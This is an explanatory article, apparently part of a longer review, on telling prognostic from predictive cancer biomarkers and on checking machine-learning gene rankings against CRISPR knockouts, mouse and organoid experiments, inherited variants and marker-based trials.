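In the training trial, POPLAR, atezolizumab appeared to more than double the death rate of marker-negative patients compared with docetaxel. In the new trial, OAK, marker-negative patients did slightly better on atezolizumab than on docetaxel. Such a large change between trials is a good reason to test interactions only in new patients. Virtual twins, a method that trains one model per arm and compares their predictions, also found a convincing marker in POPLAR, but the two groups defined by that marker benefited about equally in OAK.

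Arango-Argoty and colleagues conclude that PBMF's marker is predictive because the benefit was significant in positive patients and not in negative ones. That isn't an interaction test, since the two hazard ratios could still be the same within their margins of error. An approximate interaction test, calculated from the confidence intervals, gives a ratio of the two hazard ratios of 0.74 for the networks (interval about 0.50 to 1.10, p ≈ 0.14) and 0.64 for the decision tree (interval 0.44 to 0.94, p ≈ 0.02). The tree is therefore a promising candidate, but one result at this level needs to be confirmed in a third trial. Arango-Argoty and colleagues also say that any marker PBMF finds needs prospective testing.

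The publication's headline result, a 15% improvement in survival risk, comes from comparing the tree's 0.55 in positive patients with 0.65 for all patients in the trial (0.55/0.65 ≈ 0.85). It doesn't mean that 15 more patients in every hundred would survive.

PBMF would probably struggle with whole expression profiles. In simulations with 1,000 training patients, it clearly beat virtual twins when there were 3 inputs, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.918 against 0.858. With 40 inputs, 37 of them noise, the two were nearly equal at 0.650 and 0.644. A user with 15,672 genes would need to reduce them to a few dozen first. IG can divide the network's output among its inputs, but that output is the probability that a patient is marker-positive, so the IG scores wouldn't add up to an amount of benefit.

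### What a study without a control arm can still claim

A single-arm study can estimate how often patients with a given expression level respond to the drug, which is useful for advising patients and planning trials. Whether it also says anything about benefit depends on the alternative. For genes P and Q, the difference in benefit between high and low expression is

20 points − (response on the alternative when high − response on the alternative when low)

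If the alternative is no treatment, and fewer than 5% of tumours would shrink in either group, the difference must lie between 15 and 25 points. Response to the drug is then nearly the same as benefit from it. If the alternative is chemotherapy, to which many tumours respond, the term in brackets could be large. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* argues that a high response rate in a marker-positive subgroup of a single-arm trial shows nothing about whether the marker predicts benefit, because patients with a good prognosis also respond more often to chemotherapy. This is right for a choice between the drug and chemotherapy, but too strong when the alternative is no treatment.

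Survival is harder to attribute to treatment, because untreated patients live for very different lengths of time. Researchers still often support a response model by showing that predicted responders live longer. In IMvigor210, where every patient received atezolizumab, the patients COMPASS predicted would respond lived much longer than the rest. Comparing patients by predicted response is fairer than comparing them by actual response, because actual responders had to live long enough for a scan to show their response. But a model that only identified slow-growing tumours could produce the same survival gap.

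*Pretrained transformers applied to clinical studies improve predictions of treatment efficacy* (Arango-Argoty, Kipkogei and colleagues, 2025) describes a survival model, the Clinical Transformer, that illustrates the problem. Among patients who had all received checkpoint inhibitors, those with better predicted survival had a hazard ratio for death of 0.29 compared with the rest. But the model also predicted survival in about 6,000 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas whom the study lists as untreated, using immune and other tumour features derived from RNA. It correctly ordered pairs of these patients by survival 73% of the time, compared with 65% to 72% in four immunotherapy datasets. Such features can therefore predict survival without the drug, although the percentages aren't directly comparable because the mix of cancer types differs.

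The study also altered immune features in the profiles of patients who had never had immunotherapy and identified a subset who might benefit from it. It reports validating this in three treated cohorts. Cohorts in which everyone received immunotherapy can confirm that such patients live longer on it than others do, but not that they gain more from it.

Some researchers add a synthetic control arm of patients from other sources who received a different treatment. In a second version of the preprint, Arango-Argoty, Bikiel and colleagues (2024) used single-arm studies with such controls to find markers for two more phase 3 trials, and reported improvements in survival risk of at least 10%. If the borrowed patients respond 5 points less often than true controls would in both expression groups, the estimated benefit is 5 points too high in each, but the difference between the groups is still correct.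 An error in only one group makes that difference wrong. If borrowed patients with high P respond 30% of the time instead of 40%, the inhibitor seems to add 30 points when P is high and 20 when it is low, so a prognostic gene looks predictive.

An easier check is to run the frozen model on patients who received another treatment, ideally the control arm of a randomised trial. If predicted responders also live longer on chemotherapy, the survival gap is at least partly prognostic. The researcher has to compare the gap in each arm of the same trial to find out whether any of it reflects extra benefit from the inhibitor.

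## Testing a gene's effect by experiment

A randomised trial can show that patients with high expression of a gene gain more from a drug, but not that the gene is the reason. High expression may only mark a type of tumour in which the drug works well. To find out whether the gene itself affects response, researchers have to change it, or find people who inherited a more or less active version of it, and compare responses to the drug.

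### Changing a gene in the computer

The easiest approach is to set the gene's value to zero in the model's input and rerun the model. This shows only whether the model relies on the gene. The model may not use a transcription factor that affects response through its target, and it may rely on a gene that only marks T cells, so the result can understate or overstate the effect of a real knockout.

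Model predictions sometimes match laboratory results. Earlier experiments had shown that cells without *LRP8*, a gene that helps cells maintain their selenium levels, die more easily by ferroptosis. Connell and colleagues found that ChemProbe likewise predicted that *LRP8*-knockout cells would be more sensitive than ordinary cells to four compounds that trigger ferroptosis. But the experimental result was already known, and one gene can't show how often such predictions are right.

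Other models predict how the rest of the genes would react to the change, which a response model can't do. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* tested several of them on cells in which an earlier experiment had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs, and they did not beat the baselines. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, says many benchmarks agree with this result, but considers the question open because some newer ones use measures on which the large models do better. In *Closing the loop* (2025), training a model on the results of actual perturbations increased the share of its positive predictions about T cells that were correct.

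### What each experiment can support

None of the experiments in the table shows whether a model relies on a gene, since that is a fact about the model.

| Experiment | Claim it can support | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| CRISPR in a tumour cell line, with and without the drug | Changing the gene changes response, in these cells | The immune system, blood vessels and the rest of the body |
| A drug against the gene's product | Changing the protein's activity changes response | Effects of the drug on other proteins |
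| CRISPR or drugs in organoids | Changing the gene changes response, in a patient's tumour cells | Usually immune cells and blood vessels |
| Mouse models | Changing the gene changes response, in a living animal | Differences between mice and patients |
| Inherited variants in treated patients | Changing the gene changes response, in people | Small effects, and variants that also act on other genes |
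| A trial that randomises treatment within marker groups | The gene carries information about response and marks who benefits | Whether changing the gene would do anything |

#### Cells in a dish

CRISPR uses a short guide RNA to lead a protein to a chosen gene. The standard version cuts and disables the gene. CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) leaves the DNA intact but suppresses the gene's expression, and CRISPR activation raises it. An older tool, small interfering RNA (siRNA), destroys a gene's RNA copies for a few days.

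Researchers need to compare the knockout with and without the drug, because losing some genes harms cells even without the drug. Suppose ordinary cells grow to 100 without the drug and 40 with it, while knockout cells grow to 50 and 20. The drug cut both to 40% of their untreated number, so the knockout didn't change the drug's effect, even though there are half as many treated knockout cells as treated ordinary ones. If the treated knockout cells had grown to only 5, that would be 10% of their untreated number, and the knockout would have made the cells more sensitive.

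A pooled screen tests nearly every gene at once. In *Integrating functional genomics and proteomics identifies Folate Carrier SLC19A1 as a predictor*, Pantazis, Pomeroy and Palmer (2025) used CRISPRi to suppress 18,905 genes in lymphoma cells, generally one gene per cell. They used five guides per gene, plus 1,895 scrambled guides that target nothing. After two weeks of repeated drug doses, they counted the guides by sequencing. If a guide was rarer in treated cells than in untreated cells, suppressing its gene had made cells more sensitive to the treatment.

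They then measured protein levels and drug sensitivity in 30 lymphoma cultures. For each of five drugs, only two to five genes both changed sensitivity when suppressed and had protein levels that correlated with sensitivity across the cultures. The clearest case was *SLC19A1*, whose protein carries the drug pralatrexate into cells. Requiring both results makes sense because a gene that every lymphoma expresses equally could strongly affect a drug and still be useless for telling patients apart. Pantazis and colleagues tested the value of selecting people by *SLC19A1* only in simulated trials, so the evidence doesn't yet extend to patients.

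A tumour cell line has no immune system. This matters less for pralatrexate, which kills cancer cells directly, than for a checkpoint inhibitor, which works through T cells. Knocking out *CXCL13* in a melanoma line and adding a PD-1 antibody would show almost nothing about how the gene affects response, because the culture lacks both the T cells that make most of the *CXCL13* and the T cells that the antibody is meant to reactivate.

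#### Organoids, mice and drugs

Researchers can test edited tumour cells against the immune system by mixing them with killer T cells, or by implanting them in both normal mice and mice without working immunity. If a knockout shrinks tumours only in the normal mice, the gene probably protects the tumour from immune attack. *Comprehensive analysis of single-cell and bulk RNA sequencing data* combined 17 such datasets from seven published studies to rank genes by how strongly their loss affected immune killing. However, *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* notes that experiments that change many genes and measure individual cells work mainly in cell lines. Implanted mouse tumours also grow within weeks, whereas a patient's tumour and immune system may have adapted to each other for years.

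Organoids are small three-dimensional cultures that researchers can grow from a patient's tumour. They keep more of the tumour's structure than a cell line does. Xenografts, which are human tumours growing in mice, also have a blood supply, but only mice with weak immune systems accept them. Ordinary xenografts are therefore suitable for testing chemotherapy but not checkpoint inhibitors.

Targeting the gene's product with a drug is the experiment closest to a treatment, because a good result suggests a combination to try in patients. But most drugs act on more than one protein. Researchers can check whether the effect comes from the intended protein by giving the drug to cells that lack that protein, where it should make no difference, and by repeating the experiment with a chemically unrelated drug against the same protein.

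#### Inherited variants

Inherited variation provides a natural experiment in people. Parents pass on one of their two copies of a gene at random, so a variant that raises the gene's expression is unlikely to be linked to the hospital or the biopsy site. Researchers estimate the gene's effect as

(variant's effect on the log odds of response)/(variant's effect on expression)

Suppose each copy of a variant raises *CXCL13* by 0.2 standard deviations. Litchfield and colleagues found a pooled odds ratio for response of 1.38 per standard deviation of *CXCL13*, which is 0.32 in log odds. If that whole association were causal, each copy would raise the log odds of response by 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064. If the variant makes up 30% of all copies of the gene and 30% of patients respond, detecting an effect this small would take about 21,000 treated patients, far more than response cohorts include.

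The variant may also act on a neighbouring gene, or affect expression in blood but not in a tumour. Disease studies have far more participants. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* used inherited variants to pick seven candidate genes for an inflammatory disease of the spine. The researchers then deleted the genes in a computer model. They describe the size of the predicted change as a way to set priorities, "not direct causal proof".

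#### Trials that choose treatment by a marker

These trials change the treatment, not the gene, so they test whether a marker is useful. The result depends on the design. Gene P in the earlier table, for example, was purely prognostic. If a trial gave the inhibitor to patients with high P and chemotherapy to the rest, the response rates would be 60% and 20%, although the inhibitor adds 20 points in both groups. Randomising treatment within each group and testing for an interaction would reveal the equal benefit.

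Pantazis and colleagues describe two lymphoma trials that had good results but leave such questions open. In ECHELON-2, combining chemotherapy with brentuximab vedotin, a drug aimed at the protein CD30, improved survival. The trial enrolled only patients whose tumours carried CD30, so it can't show that they gain more than others would. GUIDANCE-01 gave each of six lymphoma subtypes its own targeted drug on top of standard treatment. Survival improved, but Pantazis and colleagues note that it is unclear which of the six drug-subtype pairings were right.

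The I-SPY2 breast cancer trial used markers such as hormone receptors and HER2 to decide which treatment arms patients could enter, so the arms contain different mixes of tumours. A researcher who uses its data to test a gene therefore has to compare patients with the same markers.

### A fair test of a ranking

Knocking out one gene tests that gene. Testing whether a ranking finds genes with real effects takes many genes and a comparison group.

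1. Fix the list of top genes before the experiment. For each one, write down whether a knockout should raise or lower sensitivity, and roughly by how much.
2. Choose as many control genes from low in the ranking, matched to the top genes on expression and on how much their loss slows growth without the drug. Knocking out a silent gene does nothing, so unmatched controls would flatter any ranking.
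3. Use several guides per gene and more than one cell line, and confirm that the gene's RNA or protein really fell. Include guides that target nothing, to measure the noise.
4. Label the genes with codes, so that the people who measure survival and fit the curves don't know which are the top genes.
5. Define a hit in advance. Then compare hit rates, directions and effect sizes between the two groups, and report every gene.

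Suppose 6 of 20 top genes change drug sensitivity. Without controls, that would look like a success. If 4 of 20 control genes do the same, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −17 to +37. There are 10 hits among 40 genes, and if the ranking were useless, the chance that at least six of them would fall in the top group is

Σₖ C(20, k) × C(20, 10 − k)/C(40, 10) = 0.36, for k = 6 to 10

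where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* genes from *n*. A useless ranking would therefore do this well more than a third of the time. The result doesn't show that the ranking is useless either, because the interval also includes a large advantage. With four hits among the controls, 11 of the 20 top genes would have to be hits to reach p < 0.05 in a two-sided test. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 20% takes about 290 genes per group, which is practical in a pooled screen but hardly one gene at a time. The six genes may still be worth following up, since the evidence that each affects these cells doesn't depend on the ranking.

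Predicting the direction of a gene's effect adds information, but the chance of guessing it correctly can be well above 50%. *Simultaneous capture of single cell RNA-seq, ATAC-seq, and CRISPR perturbation* reports a genome-wide CRISPRi screen in leukaemia cells treated with dasatinib. Suppression made the cells less sensitive to the drug for 800 genes and more sensitive for 164. These hits make up roughly 5% of human genes, so a random control gene will sometimes be a hit, and 83% of them reduced sensitivity when suppressed. If a researcher predicts reduced sensitivity for six genes that turn out to be hits, all six predictions will be right by luck about a third of the time, compared with 1 time in 64 if both directions were equally common.

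### Rankings that researchers have checked

Knockout tests of genes ranked by a neural network seem to be rare, and tests with control genes rarer still. Hostallero, Wei and colleagues came close to the design above in *Preclinical-to-clinical Anti-cancer Drug Response Prediction and Biomarker Identification Using TINDL* (2023). Their network, TINDL, learns drug response from cell lines, and they ranked its genes with CXPlain, an attribution method that trains a second network to explain the first. For the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, they tested the nine top genes. They also tested *JAK2*, ranked 19th, because of its role in a known cancer pathway. Suppressing the genes one at a time with siRNA significantly changed tamoxifen sensitivity for all ten in MCF7 breast cancer cells and for seven in a second line, T47D.

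The result of ten hits from ten genes is hard to interpret because the experiment had no control genes, only an siRNA that targets nothing. If the same test would flag half of all genes, ten randomly chosen genes would all be hits about once in a thousand tries. If it would flag 90%, they would all be hits about a third of the time. The background rate could be high because a change in either direction counted as a hit, and the repeated measurements came from technical replicates, which make small shifts look more certain than they are. The two genes with the largest effects, *RPS6* and *RPL13*, encode parts of the ribosome, which makes all of a cell's proteins, so losing them could alter the response to many drugs. The experiment is good evidence that several of these genes affect tamoxifen response in these cells, but weak evidence that the ranking is better than a random choice.

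Many studies compare their top genes with the literature instead. In *Neural interaction explainable AI predicts drug response across cancers*, Keyl, Keyl and colleagues (2025) trained a network called NeurixAI on about 547,000 measurements of 1,135 drugs in 476 cancer cell lines. They scored 19,193 genes with layer-wise relevance propagation, not IG. Some results fit known biology. *MDM2* ranked in the top 0.01% for idasanutlin, which blocks the MDM2 protein, and high *ABCB1*, whose protein pumps drugs out of cells, contributed to predicted resistance to vincristine and vinblastine. But *MAP2K1*, which encodes a target of the MEK inhibitors, ranked in the bottom fifth for those inhibitors.

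Keyl and colleagues checked the resistance genes against published studies and did no new experiments. The quality of that support varies. For *TUSC3*, which the model linked to vincristine response, they cite work on a different drug in brain tumours. Two of the top genes for MEK inhibitors, *CCDC188* and *ODF3L1*, are known mainly from sperm production, and Keyl and colleagues say one must assume they have no mechanistic role in the response. They also report that all the top genes they display had significantly higher importance scores than the background of all genes, but this was bound to happen because they picked those genes for their high scores. They state that the associations don't imply causation.

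Papers often support IG rankings by citing earlier reports about the top genes. *Cancer Drug Sensitivity Prediction Based on Deep Transfer Learning* lists the ten genes with the highest IG scores for the drug epothilone B in each of three cell lines. The metallothionein 1M gene ranked first in two of them, and the paper cites reports that link this gene to the spread of stomach cancer and to breast cancer. Those reports are about the disease, not epothilone B.

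A new experiment can contradict a gene list, which a literature search seldom does. *Resistance signatures manifested in early drug response across cancer types and species* describes groups of genes that are more or less active in drug-resistant cells. The researchers tested them with a genome-wide knockout screen. They deliberately chose a cancer type and a drug, prexasertib, that were absent from their earlier data. If the more active genes cause resistance, knocking them out should sensitise cells more than knocking out the less active ones. This held for two groups of genes. In a third, from fast-dividing cells, knocking out the more active genes made the cells less sensitive. The researchers relate the pattern to how prexasertib kills cells, by disrupting DNA copying. That is plausible, but anyone using the signatures to choose a target for a new drug would need to know beforehand whether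 knocking out the genes would make cells more or less sensitive.

### *SLFN11* and drugs that damage DNA

*SLFN11* has much stronger support than most top-ranked genes. Its protein blocks DNA copying in cells where copying is already under stress, which makes those cells easier to kill with drugs that damage DNA. TINDL ranked the gene first for six drugs, including cisplatin and gemcitabine. Hostallero and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which *SLFN11* expression made cancer cells more sensitive to such drugs.

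In *Systematic identification of pan-cancer single-gene expression biomarkers in drug high-throughput screens*, Kutkaite, Avar and colleagues (2026) found the same gene using ridge regression instead of a neural network. They fitted their models to 778 cell lines, after standardising each gene's expression within each cancer type so that tissue differences would not dominate. *SLFN11* was among the top ten genes in 68% of the models for drugs that target DNA replication, and it stood out again in a second collection of cell lines. Standardising typically moved *SLFN11* up by about 6,000 places in the ranking.

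They also suppressed *SLFN11* with siRNA in melanoma cells and report that gemcitabine became less effective, as expected. But the printed EC50, the dose that produces half of the drug's maximum effect, was 4.09 nM in control cells and 1.46 nM in cells with less *SLFN11*, and a lower EC50 normally means greater sensitivity. The two numbers may have been swapped, or the drug may have killed fewer of the cells with less *SLFN11* even at high doses, which the EC50 doesn't measure. This experiment adds little to the earlier ones until someone explains the discrepancy.

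In cell lines, then, *SLFN11* both helps predict drug response and affects it. Its role is harder to assess in patients. Kutkaite and colleagues note that bulk RNA readings can differ from the amount of *SLFN11* RNA in the cancer cells, so a clinical test may require staining the tissue or locating the RNA in it. They propose testing their markers next in organoids and xenografts. A randomised comparison would still be needed to show that *SLFN11* identifies patients who benefit more from a DNA-damaging drug than from an alternative.

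### Comparing attribution scores with measured interventions

Passigan and Kellis (2026), in *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling*, compared IG scores directly with knockout data. Their network takes the gene expression of cells before and after a CRISPR knockout and predicts which gene was knocked out. They trained it on about 270,000 before-and-after pairs from 17 cell lines.

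They then gave the network an invented "after" profile for A549 lung cancer cells, in which the expression of 155 genes went down and that of 2 went up, each in the direction associated with longer survival. Two versions of the network, neither trained on A549, ranked *TTK* 18th and 17th among 17,225 candidate knockouts. *TTK* helps control cell division, and its own expression was unchanged in the profile. IG divided the rise in *TTK*'s score among the 157 changes, and the fall in expression of *MAD2L1*, another cell-division gene, contributed most.

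Passigan and Kellis checked the IG scores against existing measurements of cells in which researchers had knocked out *TTK*. They asked whether the knockout moved the genes with high scores furthest in the requested direction. They also compared the same scores with the effects of other knockouts to estimate how much agreement to expect by chance.

| Cell line | Correlation with the *TTK* knockout | Percentile among other knockouts | Other knockouts compared |
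|---|---|---|---|
| A549 | 0.492 | 98.8 | 4,654 |
| DANG | 0.278 | 88.5 | 520 |

The A549 result is well above chance, although about 55 other knockouts matched the scores at least as well. The DANG result is much weaker. Both concern a single gene that Passigan and Kellis chose after seeing the results of their screen. They also test less than people usually infer from a gene ranking. The IG scores are for *MAD2L1* and the other requested changes, but researchers knocked out *TTK*. The correlation therefore shows that the network relies on genes that *TTK* affects, not what knocking out *MAD2L1* would do. The outcome was gene expression, not survival or drug response.

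The screen gave mixed results overall. It produced 19 nominations, 17 of which had knockout data. Ten of those 17 knockouts ranked in the top quarter of their cell line for moving expression in the requested direction, compared with about four expected by chance. The other seven were in the bottom half. Three genes appear twice among the 19, so the cases aren't independent. Across all the candidates with measurements, the network's scores barely correlated with the measured effects (−0.16 to 0.08 in 14 cell lines). The same knockout's measured effect in other cell lines was a better predictor in every line, with a correlation of 0.68 in A549. Passigan and Kellis caution that this comparison is unfair because the network never receives those measurements. Still, a researcher who has them should look at them before consulting the network.

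A correct nomination can also come with an unreliable explanation. The network nominated *CKS2* in two melanoma lines, and the measured *CKS2* knockouts did well in both, at the 95th and 90th percentiles. But the IG scores for the 170 requested changes were uncorrelated between the lines (−0.003). Lowering *SKP2* counted against *CKS2* in one line (−0.33) and had by far the largest score in its favour in the other (+1.24). Each line had its own version of the network, so the difference could come from the cells or from the training.

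*Central Dogma Transformer II* reports much closer agreement, using plain gradients in a model trained to predict the effects of CRISPRi. For five genes whose suppression was not in the training data, the gradients correlated at 0.82 on average with how much the expression of 2,361 other genes changed when researchers suppressed each one. A gene whose expression varies a lot could have both a large gradient and a large measured change, so the result needs a control for variability. It also doesn't show that suppressing the genes with large gradients would have large effects.

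IG did poorly in the interferon-beta experiment, where researchers had treated real cells and therefore knew what caused the change. Michiels and colleagues report that the top five to ten IG genes included no more of the expected regulators than chance would give. In the regulatory network inferred by the SCENIC program, IG ranked the genes at the top of the hierarchy below those one to three steps downstream. Because that network is only inferred, this doesn't prove that IG missed the true regulators. But nearly all of IG's top ten genes changed expression after treatment, so a laboratory that knocked them out would probably have tested genes that respond to interferon-beta rather than genes that control the response.
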